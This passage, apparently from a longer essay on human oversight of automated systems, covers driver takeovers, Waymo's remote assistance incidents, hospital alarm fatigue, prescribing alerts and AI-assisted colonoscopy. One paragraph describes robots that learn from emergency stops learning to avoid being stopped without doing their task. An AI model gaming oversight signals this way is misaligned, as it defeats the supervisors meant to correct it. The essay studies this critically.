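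This is a sound attitude as long as the driver can take over in time. But a supervisor's safe set depends on their own reactions as well as the machine. At 20 m/s, someone who expects to react in half a second but takes a full second has 10 metres less room than they thought, even if they know exactly how the brakes perform. Reactions may also get worse with experience. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, drew on the same interviews and found that drivers became complacent over time with Autopilot, from letting their minds wander to falling asleep.

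### Judging a situation unsafe and acting on it

It is also hard to infer people's beliefs from their interventions because they may decide that something is unsafe well before they act. Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, tried to find that earlier moment in recordings of a small wheeled robot driving off-road. Three annotators watched the approach to each intervention and marked the first frame at which carrying on would lead the robot into the hazard. Kang and Seo took the median of the three times and trained an alarm to recognise the marked moments from the robot's camera.

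At five new sites, the alarm went off between the marked moment and the intervention in 85 of 142 events. In 64 of those, it went off more than two seconds before the person took control, so the gap between judgement and action in those events must have been longer than two seconds. When Kang and Seo trained the same alarm on the interventions instead, it caught only 34 events. People often take over some time after the danger becomes visible, so an alarm trained on takeovers recognises it late.

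The annotators were not the people supervising the robot, and they knew an intervention was coming, which makes it easier to see danger early. At three of the five sites, which supplied 81 of the events, a person was steering the robot remotely, so those events are a poor guide to takeovers from automation. The study therefore supports the existence of a gap more strongly than any particular estimate of its length.

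If the gap is real, McPherson and colleagues' method will make supervisors look more trusting than they are. Someone who decides at 70 metres that the robot has to stop, and acts a second later at 50, seems to believe it brakes at 4 m/s², but may actually believe it brakes at less than 3 m/s². A robot that began braking at 50 metres would prevent some of this person's interventions but still make them nervous every time.

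People may also step in for reasons that have little to do with where the robot is. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight people supervising a simulated robot that handled objects. The quality of the robot's next action was nearly the same whether or not the person intervened. Interventions tended to come after the robot had made little or no progress for a while, so two people watching a robot in the same position might act differently because of what they had just seen. The result may not carry over to a vehicle heading for a tree, since a stalled robot in a simulation is annoying rather than dangerous, but it gives reason to doubt that one fixed boundary explains every intervention. The corrections were also often worse than what the robot did once it had finished learning, so a needless intervention can lead to a worse action as well as take up the supervisor's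 attention.

### Changing the machine or teaching the person

When a supervisor expects too little of a machine, it is usually easier to change the machine. A robot that brakes or turns early loses some time, but the supervisor can see that it has detected the obstacle. Suiting several supervisors at once is harder. Of the 11 people in McPherson and colleagues' experiment, three had safe sets resembling the standard rule, three had sets resembling the cautious rule, and five preferred gradual turns that began early. A robot adjusted to one of them might surprise the supervisor on the next shift.

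A designer can also go too far in reducing how often the supervisor has to intervene. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) analyses robots that learn from emergency stops, and warns that a robot may learn to avoid being stopped without learning to do its task. For example, a delivery robot would need no interventions if it never left the depot. The remedy is to give the robot a separate measure of whether it is doing its task.

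The robot's safe set can also be wrong. Computing one exactly is impractical for many robots, so engineers train models to approximate it. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) compares training methods on 15 simulated systems. With the best method, fewer than 1.2 percent of the states that the model classed as safe were actually unsafe. Another method classed every state as unsafe on three systems, including a drone, which would leave the robot unable to do any useful work. A supervisor who disagrees with the robot is therefore sometimes right, and a robot that treats every unexpected intervention as human error would draw the wrong conclusion in those cases.

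Changing the robot's behaviour does much less for an optimistic supervisor, because the robot cannot brake as hard as the supervisor expects. A supervisor who believes it can brake at 8 m/s² when it can only manage 6 will step in at three quarters of the necessary stopping distance, whatever the speed, and the robot will hit the obstacle at half its initial speed. Slowing from 20 m/s to 10 therefore reduces the impact speed from 10 m/s to 5 but does not prevent the collision. The robot can also brake at the edge of its own safe set, regardless of what the supervisor believes, but only for obstacles it has detected. For the ones it misses, the supervisor has to know how hard the robot can actually brake.

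Some evidence suggests that teaching works. In the simulator, the well-informed drivers from the 2020 study reacted faster to the undetected motorcycle than the owners in Carney and colleagues' study did after six months of experience, and they knew more about the system's limits. This comparison overstates the benefit of training, because the researchers had picked those drivers partly for what they already knew. Experience is more useful when it includes failures. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality* describes an experiment in which drivers used adaptive cruise control in four simulator sessions. One group met only routine difficulties, and the other also met rare ones. The drivers who met rare difficulties understood the system better, according to ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS*. On the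 road, a driver might not meet a rare difficulty for years, and the first one might cause a crash.

But the Volvo trial showed that drivers can understand a limit on a test and still fail to act on it at the wheel. Lessons also go out of date when the machine changes. One FSD user told Mukherjee and colleagues that drivers had to rebuild their trust after each software update as they learned what the car could and could not do. Another described intersections where the car had behaved the same way 98 times out of 100 and then suddenly did something else. No course can give people an accurate mental model of a machine that behaves like that.

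The best use of training may be to teach people one reliable sign. If the robot in the braking example always began to slow 53 metres before an obstacle, at a gentle 3.75 m/s², a supervisor would not need to know how hard it could brake. They would only need to learn to press the button if the robot had not started braking by that point, and they would have a full second to do it. The manufacturer would have to keep this braking behaviour the same through every update. The supervisor would still have to notice when the robot failed to brake, after hundreds of approaches in which it had braked on time.

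## Remote human help for driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to notice that it has failed to brake, and usually nobody is following its trip remotely either. When a taxi run by Waymo, the leading American operator, encounters an ambiguous situation, its software sends a question to a remote worker, whom the company calls an agent. The agent replies with information or advice, then returns to a pool to wait for the next request, which may come from a car in another city. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that agents do not continuously monitor any car and that the car can use or reject what they tell it.

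In February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how they use remote workers. Their replies, in a file that opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, describe broadly similar arrangements. Waymo's agents do anything from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. At Motional, the car has usually stopped or slowed to a crawl before an agent gets involved. A Level 3 car issues a transition demand because it needs its driver to take over, but these driverless vehicles are supposed to stay safe even if nobody responds. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, wrote that a lorry that received no response would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

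Remote agents don't have to watch the road for long periods as safety drivers do, but they have to judge a street they haven't been watching, usually within seconds.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to stop. It was daylight and clear. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next.

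An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by, this time on the Waymo's side of the road, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

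Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month earlier, for what looks like a different fault. According to Waymo's submission to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars had been stopping for a bus, then moving off again because the software wrongly calculated that they were in the bus's way. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. In the January case, the car waited and sent a query, and a person answered it wrongly.

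On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo said that every car had it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The NTSB is also investigating a case from 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*), and has not yet determined the probable cause of the January incident. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), so it may not appear before 2027.

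### Judging a scene from cold

The NTSB has not said what the agent saw or why the answer was "No", so any explanation is inference. The other drivers may have misled the agent. Four cars had passed the bus before the answer arrived, and someone who first sees a parked bus with traffic flowing past it has some reason to think its signals are off. A person sitting in the Waymo could have watched the bus pull up and the stop arms swing out. A brief look might also catch the flashing lights while they are dark, but the stop arms stay out between flashes, so a clear picture should have been enough to answer correctly.

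The air traffic controllers in Willems and Truitt's study understood traffic less well when they had only watched it, and a remote agent has not even watched it. But the controllers had to follow many aircraft at once, while this agent had to answer one question about one bus. The comparison therefore suggests that the agent was at a disadvantage, but it does not show that the disadvantage was large enough to cause this mistake.

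The work may also encourage quick answers. In its reply to the senator, Waymo said that it measures agents by correctness and handling time, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an agent answers. Agents who spend a shift on questions that mostly turn out not to matter could develop something like approval fatigue. But Waymo takes agents off live work after a mistake until they have had more training, which gives them a strong reason to be careful.

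It is also worth asking why the car acted on the answer, given that every company told Markey its vehicles can reject bad advice. This is easy to do when the sensors contradict the advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. It is much harder when the advice answers a question that the software could not settle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software is 90 percent sure the signals are active and expects agents to be right 99 percent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active falls to

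(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.083,

or about 8 percent. A car that simply went with the likelier answer would drive on, even though its own first judgement was right.

But 8 percent is still far too high, because wrongly passing the bus could kill a child, while waiting needlessly wastes a minute. A designer could let the car accept one agent's "Yes" but require two agents to say "No" before it moves. In this example, a second independent "No" would lower the probability to below 0.1 percent. The benefit would be smaller if both agents were looking at the same misleading video.

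### What the companies would not disclose

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles. Most did give the one-way delay in sending information between vehicle and agent. A dash means the report lists no figure.

| Company | Usual one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
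| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the United States | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, agents in the Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office treats this spread as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also concedes that nobody has established what delay would make remote advice dangerous. When a stationary car is waiting for a yes or no, a third of a second hardly matters, because the agent takes much longer than that to read the question. The office also asked whether delay, or the lack of an American driving licence, explained the Austin mistake. Delay seems unlikely because the stop arms were out the whole time. The lack of a licence also seems unlikely, because the agent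 was in Michigan, while the Waymo agents whom the office identified as lacking American licences work in the Philippines.

The missing request rates are a more serious gap. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the cars resolve most questions themselves, and that competitors could learn from the figures. May Mobility wrote that companies have no standard way of counting requests, so comparisons could mislead. These objections are reasonable, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. That figure would have answered Waymo's objection to raw counts, and the companies did not disclose it either.

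Motional came closest to an answer. In 2022 about 90 percent of its remote sessions involved unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 percent now. This suggests that its cars have got better at going around such obstacles. It doesn't show that they need less help overall, because the total number of sessions could have risen.

Tesla's driverless taxis, which are separate from the system it sells to car owners, are the exception to the rule that remote staff advise a car but do not control it. As a last resort, a Tesla operator may take over a car that is moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph. Delay matters when an operator is driving, since a car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, but Tesla did not disclose its delay. Tesla allows this so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a more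 limited tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February it had used this only in training.

The United States has no federal standards for remote human help for driverless taxis. Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

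### How many agents a fleet needs

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on the request rate that the company keeps secret. The average number of busy agents is

busy agents = cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request / 3,600.

If every car sent one request an hour and each request took an agent 30 seconds, 25 agents would be busy on average. At three requests an hour, 75 would be busy, more than the 70 Waymo has. Both request rates and the 30 seconds are invented, so the calculation shows only how sensitive staffing is to them. The real limit is probably somewhat tighter, because agents may handle only the kinds of request they are certified for, and the 70 include a team that also deals with collisions and the police.

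A small shortage of agents soon causes long waits. If each car sends three requests an hour, the fleet sends 9,000, but 70 agents can answer only 8,400, so the backlog grows by 600 every hour. After the first hour, a new request would wait more than four minutes.

On an ordinary day, 70 agents would be more than enough at the lower rate. If requests for help from the 3,000 cars are independent, the number of busy agents averages about 25, with a standard deviation of about five, and the chance of needing 70 at once is negligible. The calculation doesn't hold when the same event causes many cars to need help at the same time.

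### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes this check as a precaution from the company's early deployment, which had worked well in smaller power cuts.

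Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for remote help rose well above normal and agents took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

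The cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Waymo says this total includes cars held up by ordinary traffic, so it overstates the effect of the unanswered questions. After more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to move the rest. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials put the number of cars moved by hand at more than 60. At the hearing the article covers, a deputy fire chief described a firefighter having to deal with a Waymo encroaching on an emergency scene.

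We would expect such a surge from the staffing example. If all 829 cars had been in the area at once and each had asked for 30 seconds of help every five minutes, they would have needed 83 agents, although they made up just over a quarter of the fleet. That request rate is again invented, and Waymo has not said how many agents were working that evening. But the cars had driven through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even occasional requests for confirmation could add up quickly.

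The power cut also weakens the claim that these cars don't depend on an answer from a remote agent. Waymo told Markey that its cars settle most questions before an agent replies, and that a car that loses its connection can find a place to pull over. At the dark junctions, the connection worked and the cars waited where they were. This kept them from driving into cross traffic, but a car stopped in a junction has not reached a minimal risk condition in any useful sense. Some robotaxis also blocked others. Stanford CIS noted in a comment that agents might then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

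Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there no longer need to send these requests. This is a better remedy than hiring enough agents for the worst evening of the year, but it addresses a problem that Waymo has already seen. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported Koopman's argument that regulators should require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would cause many problems besides dark traffic lights.

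### Leaving emergencies to the car

Remote agents have no part in avoiding collisions. In January 2026 a Waymo travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a child, who had minor injuries. The NTSB reported that an agent called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. An agent could hardly have helped sooner, because even at 17 mph a car covers about 25 metres in the time it takes to send a question to an agent in Michigan, allow the agent three seconds to consider it and receive the answer.

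The best argument for leaving people out of such moments is Waymo's crash record. In its 2026 comparison with human drivers, the company claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). An earlier version, covering its first 127 million driverless miles, found 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. If these figures are even roughly right, a car can be much safer than a human driver without anyone ready to take over.

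This is Waymo's own analysis, but it avoids one weakness of Tesla's figures for supervised driving, because a Waymo passenger cannot switch the system off when the road gets difficult. Waymo can still choose where and when its cars run, as it did when it suspended service during the power cut. The comparison covers the cars together with their remote help, so it doesn't show how the cars would perform without that help.

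An average over all crashes can also hide a particular weakness, and the crash comparison leaves out cars that illegally pass a school bus without hitting anyone. Koopman's rough estimate is that Waymo's cars break the law around school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the company's chief safety officer was confident its cars do better than people around school buses, and said none of the incidents had involved a collision. Neither claim came with enough data to settle the matter.

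On 1 March 2026, a Waymo attempting a U-turn in Austin stopped sideways across the road, blocking an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. A police officer scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff, waited about 30 seconds to get in, and needed nearly a minute more to switch off the automation and drive the car into a garage. The episode took less than three minutes, and the ambulance found another route, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). A driver at the wheel could probably have cleared the road in seconds. Taking people out of the urgent role works when the car needs to brake quickly, but here it needed someone to understand the situation quickly, and the only person who understood it and could move the car was the officer in the street. The incident strengthens the case for Tesla's low-speed remote driving, provided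 that the operator can connect in time.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo taxis drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Nobody was hurt. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar incidents, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the corrective action had not prevented new ones. The department barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

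The June recall concerned software that failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A car that does not recognise a closure would not request help with it, however many remote agents are free. If the same thing happened in November, better remote assistance would not have helped. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Meanwhile, Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who have to notice for themselves when the car has missed something.

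## Hospital alarms, prescribing alerts and clinicians working with AI

Intensive-care nurses, like Waymo's remote agents, do much of their supervising by responding to alerts. A monitor at each bed tracks the patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a limit. This supervision fails if nurses stop responding to the alarms. In 2010 a patient at an American medical centre died after several alarms for a low heart rate, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

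*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm from the 77 adult intensive-care beds at the University of California, San Francisco, over 31 days in March 2013. The monitors produced about 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Some 85 percent were silent text messages, but the rest still amounted to 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

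Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six serious heart-rhythm problems against the recorded signals, and judged 88.8 percent of them false. This figure doesn't cover alarms for blood pressure, oxygen or loose sensors. Accuracy also varied widely among the six types. According to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, an article by one of Drew's colleagues, only 3.3 percent of alarms for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm, were correct, compared with 68.7 percent for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping. A nurse who learned to doubt all heart alarms equally would seriously misjudge the most dangerous ones.

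Even true alarms often required no action from nurses. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93 percent were for episodes too short to treat. Patients could set off false alarms by brushing their teeth. The hospital had also changed the alert for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, from the manufacturer's default, a silent message, to a beep, and patients who had the condition all the time set it off repeatedly. The study by Drew and colleagues shows how much reason nurses had to stop listening to alarms, but it did not measure how nurses responded.

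### Why most alarms from an accurate monitor can be false

An alarm can be accurate and still usually be wrong, because hazards are rare. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and the alarm catches 99 percent of hazards and misfires on 1 percent of the other checks. In 100,000 checks there are 100 hazards, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them. It also sounds for 999 of the 99,900 checks in which nothing is wrong. The share of alarms that are real is

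pH / (pH + (1 − p)F) = 99 / (99 + 999) = 0.09,

where p is the proportion of checks with a hazard, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Only about 9 percent of the alarms are real. Catching every hazard instead of 99 percent of them would barely change this. The result depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate and on how common the hazard is.

| Checks in which the hazard is present | Alarms that are real |
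|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

When the same monitor is used on healthier patients, a larger share of its alarms are therefore false. This may partly explain the trouble with wearable sensors, which let hospitals monitor less seriously ill patients. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies of alerts from such devices, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff deliberately switched alarms off.

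Engineers can make an alarm sound less often by requiring stronger evidence, but it then misses more hazards. The alarm in the example has a d′ of 4.65, by the formula given earlier for telling signals from noise. If engineers raise its threshold until it misfires on only 0.1 percent of checks, without otherwise improving it, it will catch 94 percent of hazards. Nearly half of its alarms will be real, but it will miss about six hazards in 100,000 checks instead of one. The higher threshold could still be safer if it led nurses to respond to more of the real alarms. If their response rate rose from 90 percent to more than 95 percent, they would reach more patients in time.

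### Why clinicians override prescribing alerts

Whether people respond better to fewer alarms depends on why they ignore them. Prescribing software offers better evidence than bedside monitors because it records each response. It warns, for example, that a new drug may interact with one the patient already takes, and the doctor can accept the warning or override it. A 2006 review, cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), found override rates of 49 to 96 percent.

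A high override rate is compatible with three explanations. Clinicians may have learned from false alarms to distrust the system, in which case they will also ignore correct warnings. They may receive too many alerts at once to sort the important from the trivial. Or they may be responding rationally to alerts that are rarely worth acting on, while still catching the ones that matter. Only the first two explanations are alert fatigue.

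Ancker and colleagues studied three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, such as notices that a patient was due for a vaccine, and about 1,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted about 19 percent of the reminders, while clinicians accepted less than 1 percent of the drug alerts.

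Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. If those who received three per visit accepted 20 percent, for example, those who received five would accept about 10 percent. Acceptance was also 10 percent lower for every additional five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. These results fit overload from alerts better than overload from general busyness. However, the analysis compared different clinicians, and those with more reminders also tend to have more complicated patients, which it could only partly adjust for.

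Only one of six new reminders worked well at first and then faded, the pattern expected if alerts simply wore off with exposure. That reminder was for flu vaccination in older people, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

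The repeated alerts give some support to the rational explanation. Once clinicians had overridden a drug alert for a patient, they overrode later copies of it 99.9 percent of the time. A doctor who has already decided that the patient can safely take the two drugs together learns nothing from a repeat. But clinicians who dismissed alerts out of habit would produce the same rate, and they would also dismiss the alert after the patient's kidneys had begun to fail. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts but no way to check which overrides were right.

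Recent research has not settled why clinicians override so many alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, treats high override rates as part of the definition of alert fatigue, which makes it hard to tell fatigue from good judgement. It cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and reported being less vigilant than nurses who received fewer than ten. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, some staff described less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. These staff may well miss the system's correct alerts too, even though they are not worn out.

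### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

Air traffic controllers seem to keep responding to real alarms even when many alarms are false. Their software issues a conflict alert when two aircraft look likely to come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five American facilities and found that 47 percent were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones, or more cases in which aircraft came too close. Controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert went off.

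That last finding probably explains the others. These controllers were directing the traffic, so they already knew roughly where the conflicts were, and the alert was a second check. They could also judge an alert by looking at the screen in front of them. A nurse in another room may know nothing about the patient's heart rhythm until the alarm sounds, and may have to walk to the bed to check whether it is real. Taking an active part seems to make people less vulnerable to false alarms, as well as less likely to lose track of the situation, though Wickens and colleagues did not compare controllers with people who only monitored.

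Their result is also limited as evidence against the hospital findings. A comparison of five facilities could easily miss a moderate effect, and an alert that is right about half the time is far more useful than one that is right one time in nine. Other estimates for air traffic control are worse. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts for aircraft en route between airports and 91 percent of warnings that an aircraft was too low were a nuisance. At a West African centre described in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false. Two real alerts are too few to show whether controllers there would still respond to one.

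### Reducing the number of alerts

The easiest first step for hospitals is to remove alerts that nobody uses. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93 percent of alerts before it removed irrelevant warnings about drug interactions, and 86 percent afterwards. Removing the warnings could have lowered the rate by itself, even if pharmacists paid no more attention to the alerts that remained. Suppose pharmacists accept seven of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always override. They now accept seven of 50, so the override rate falls to 86 percent. The pharmacists still benefit, because they get 50 fewer pointless interruptions.

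The 2026 prescribing review describes more selective methods. A hospital can sort alerts into tiers so that only the most serious interrupt the prescriber, or require a written reason for overriding a serious alert. It can also use machine learning to suppress alerts that a particular prescriber tends to ignore. Single-site studies have shown that each method is feasible, but not that it reduces harm to patients. The machine-learning filter is especially doubtful because, if it learns from the overrides themselves, it will suppress alerts that doctors were wrong to ignore as well as those they were right to ignore. If it were trained on clinicians who override more than 99 percent of drug alerts, it would suppress nearly all of them.

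Drew and colleagues recommended that bedside monitors beep for atrial fibrillation only when it starts or stops, and that they use all seven available heart signals, since a weak signal in one or two can look like a missing heartbeat. They also wanted hospitals to be able to delay some alarms so that brief changes wouldn't set them off. About 156 of the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia were for episodes that ended too soon to need treatment, and a long enough delay would have silenced many of them. The other 12 or so would still have sounded, but later. A delay of a few seconds matters much more when a heart has stopped than when a reading is drifting slowly.

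To judge whether a change like this was safe, the hospital would also have to count the emergencies that staff noticed late or missed, before and after the change, because a fall in alarms or overrides is not enough evidence. Such cases are rare, so a single unit might need years to detect a difference.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Some medical AI assists clinicians while they do the task themselves. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the software marks suspected ones on the screen. Taking an active part should preserve the endoscopist's skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

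Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The difference of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

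Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients on days when the AI software was on. The AI looks useful compared with the 22.4 percent they found without it after its introduction, but not compared with the 28.4 percent they found before its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom it had already made less careful.

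The patients were not randomly divided between the two periods, so something else may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors find less. The total workload may have risen by less, because Poland suspended its cancer screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity for patients from the waiting list, the group the study counted. But the later patients may therefore have differed from the earlier ones in ways that age and sex don't capture.

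The drop was also uneven across centres. At one, the rate fell from 39.7 to 27.6 percent, and without that centre the overall drop would have been about 4.5 points. Its starting rate was unusually high, and such rates tend to fall on their own. Advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, were found as often per colonoscopy after the change as before, so the additional misses may mostly have been less dangerous growths.

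Osmani also doubted that anyone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suspected a change of habit instead. That seems right, and a trial in Norway supports it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The trial measured the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

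| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group got significantly worse. Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between endoscopists, the inexperienced group's gain had almost disappeared by the third phase, because the three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few of the later examinations. If the two studies' measures are comparable, the result for experienced endoscopists is precise enough to make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely. The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish ones were alternating between working with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once endoscopists no longer have the software. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which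 endoscopists' eyes moved around the screen less when they had AI, and a doctor who gets used to searching that way may do the same the next day without AI to mark the polyps.

Whether doctors miss polyps out of habit or lost skill matters for the remedy, because a habit is easier to correct, though the cause makes little difference to the patient. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that doctors who let a tool find polyps may spend the attention on other useful work, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, similar to the hand-flying practice some airlines give pilots, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as generating a hypothesis rather than proving one.

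The effects may differ for clinicians who learn with AI from the start. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who trained with AI went on to perform better than those who trained without it, but the study included only six people.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

An endoscopist can check a mark on a screen by looking at the spot it points to, but a doctor checking a chatbot's diagnosis has to compare its reasoning with their own, which is much closer to the checking problem Bainbridge described. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes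 to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

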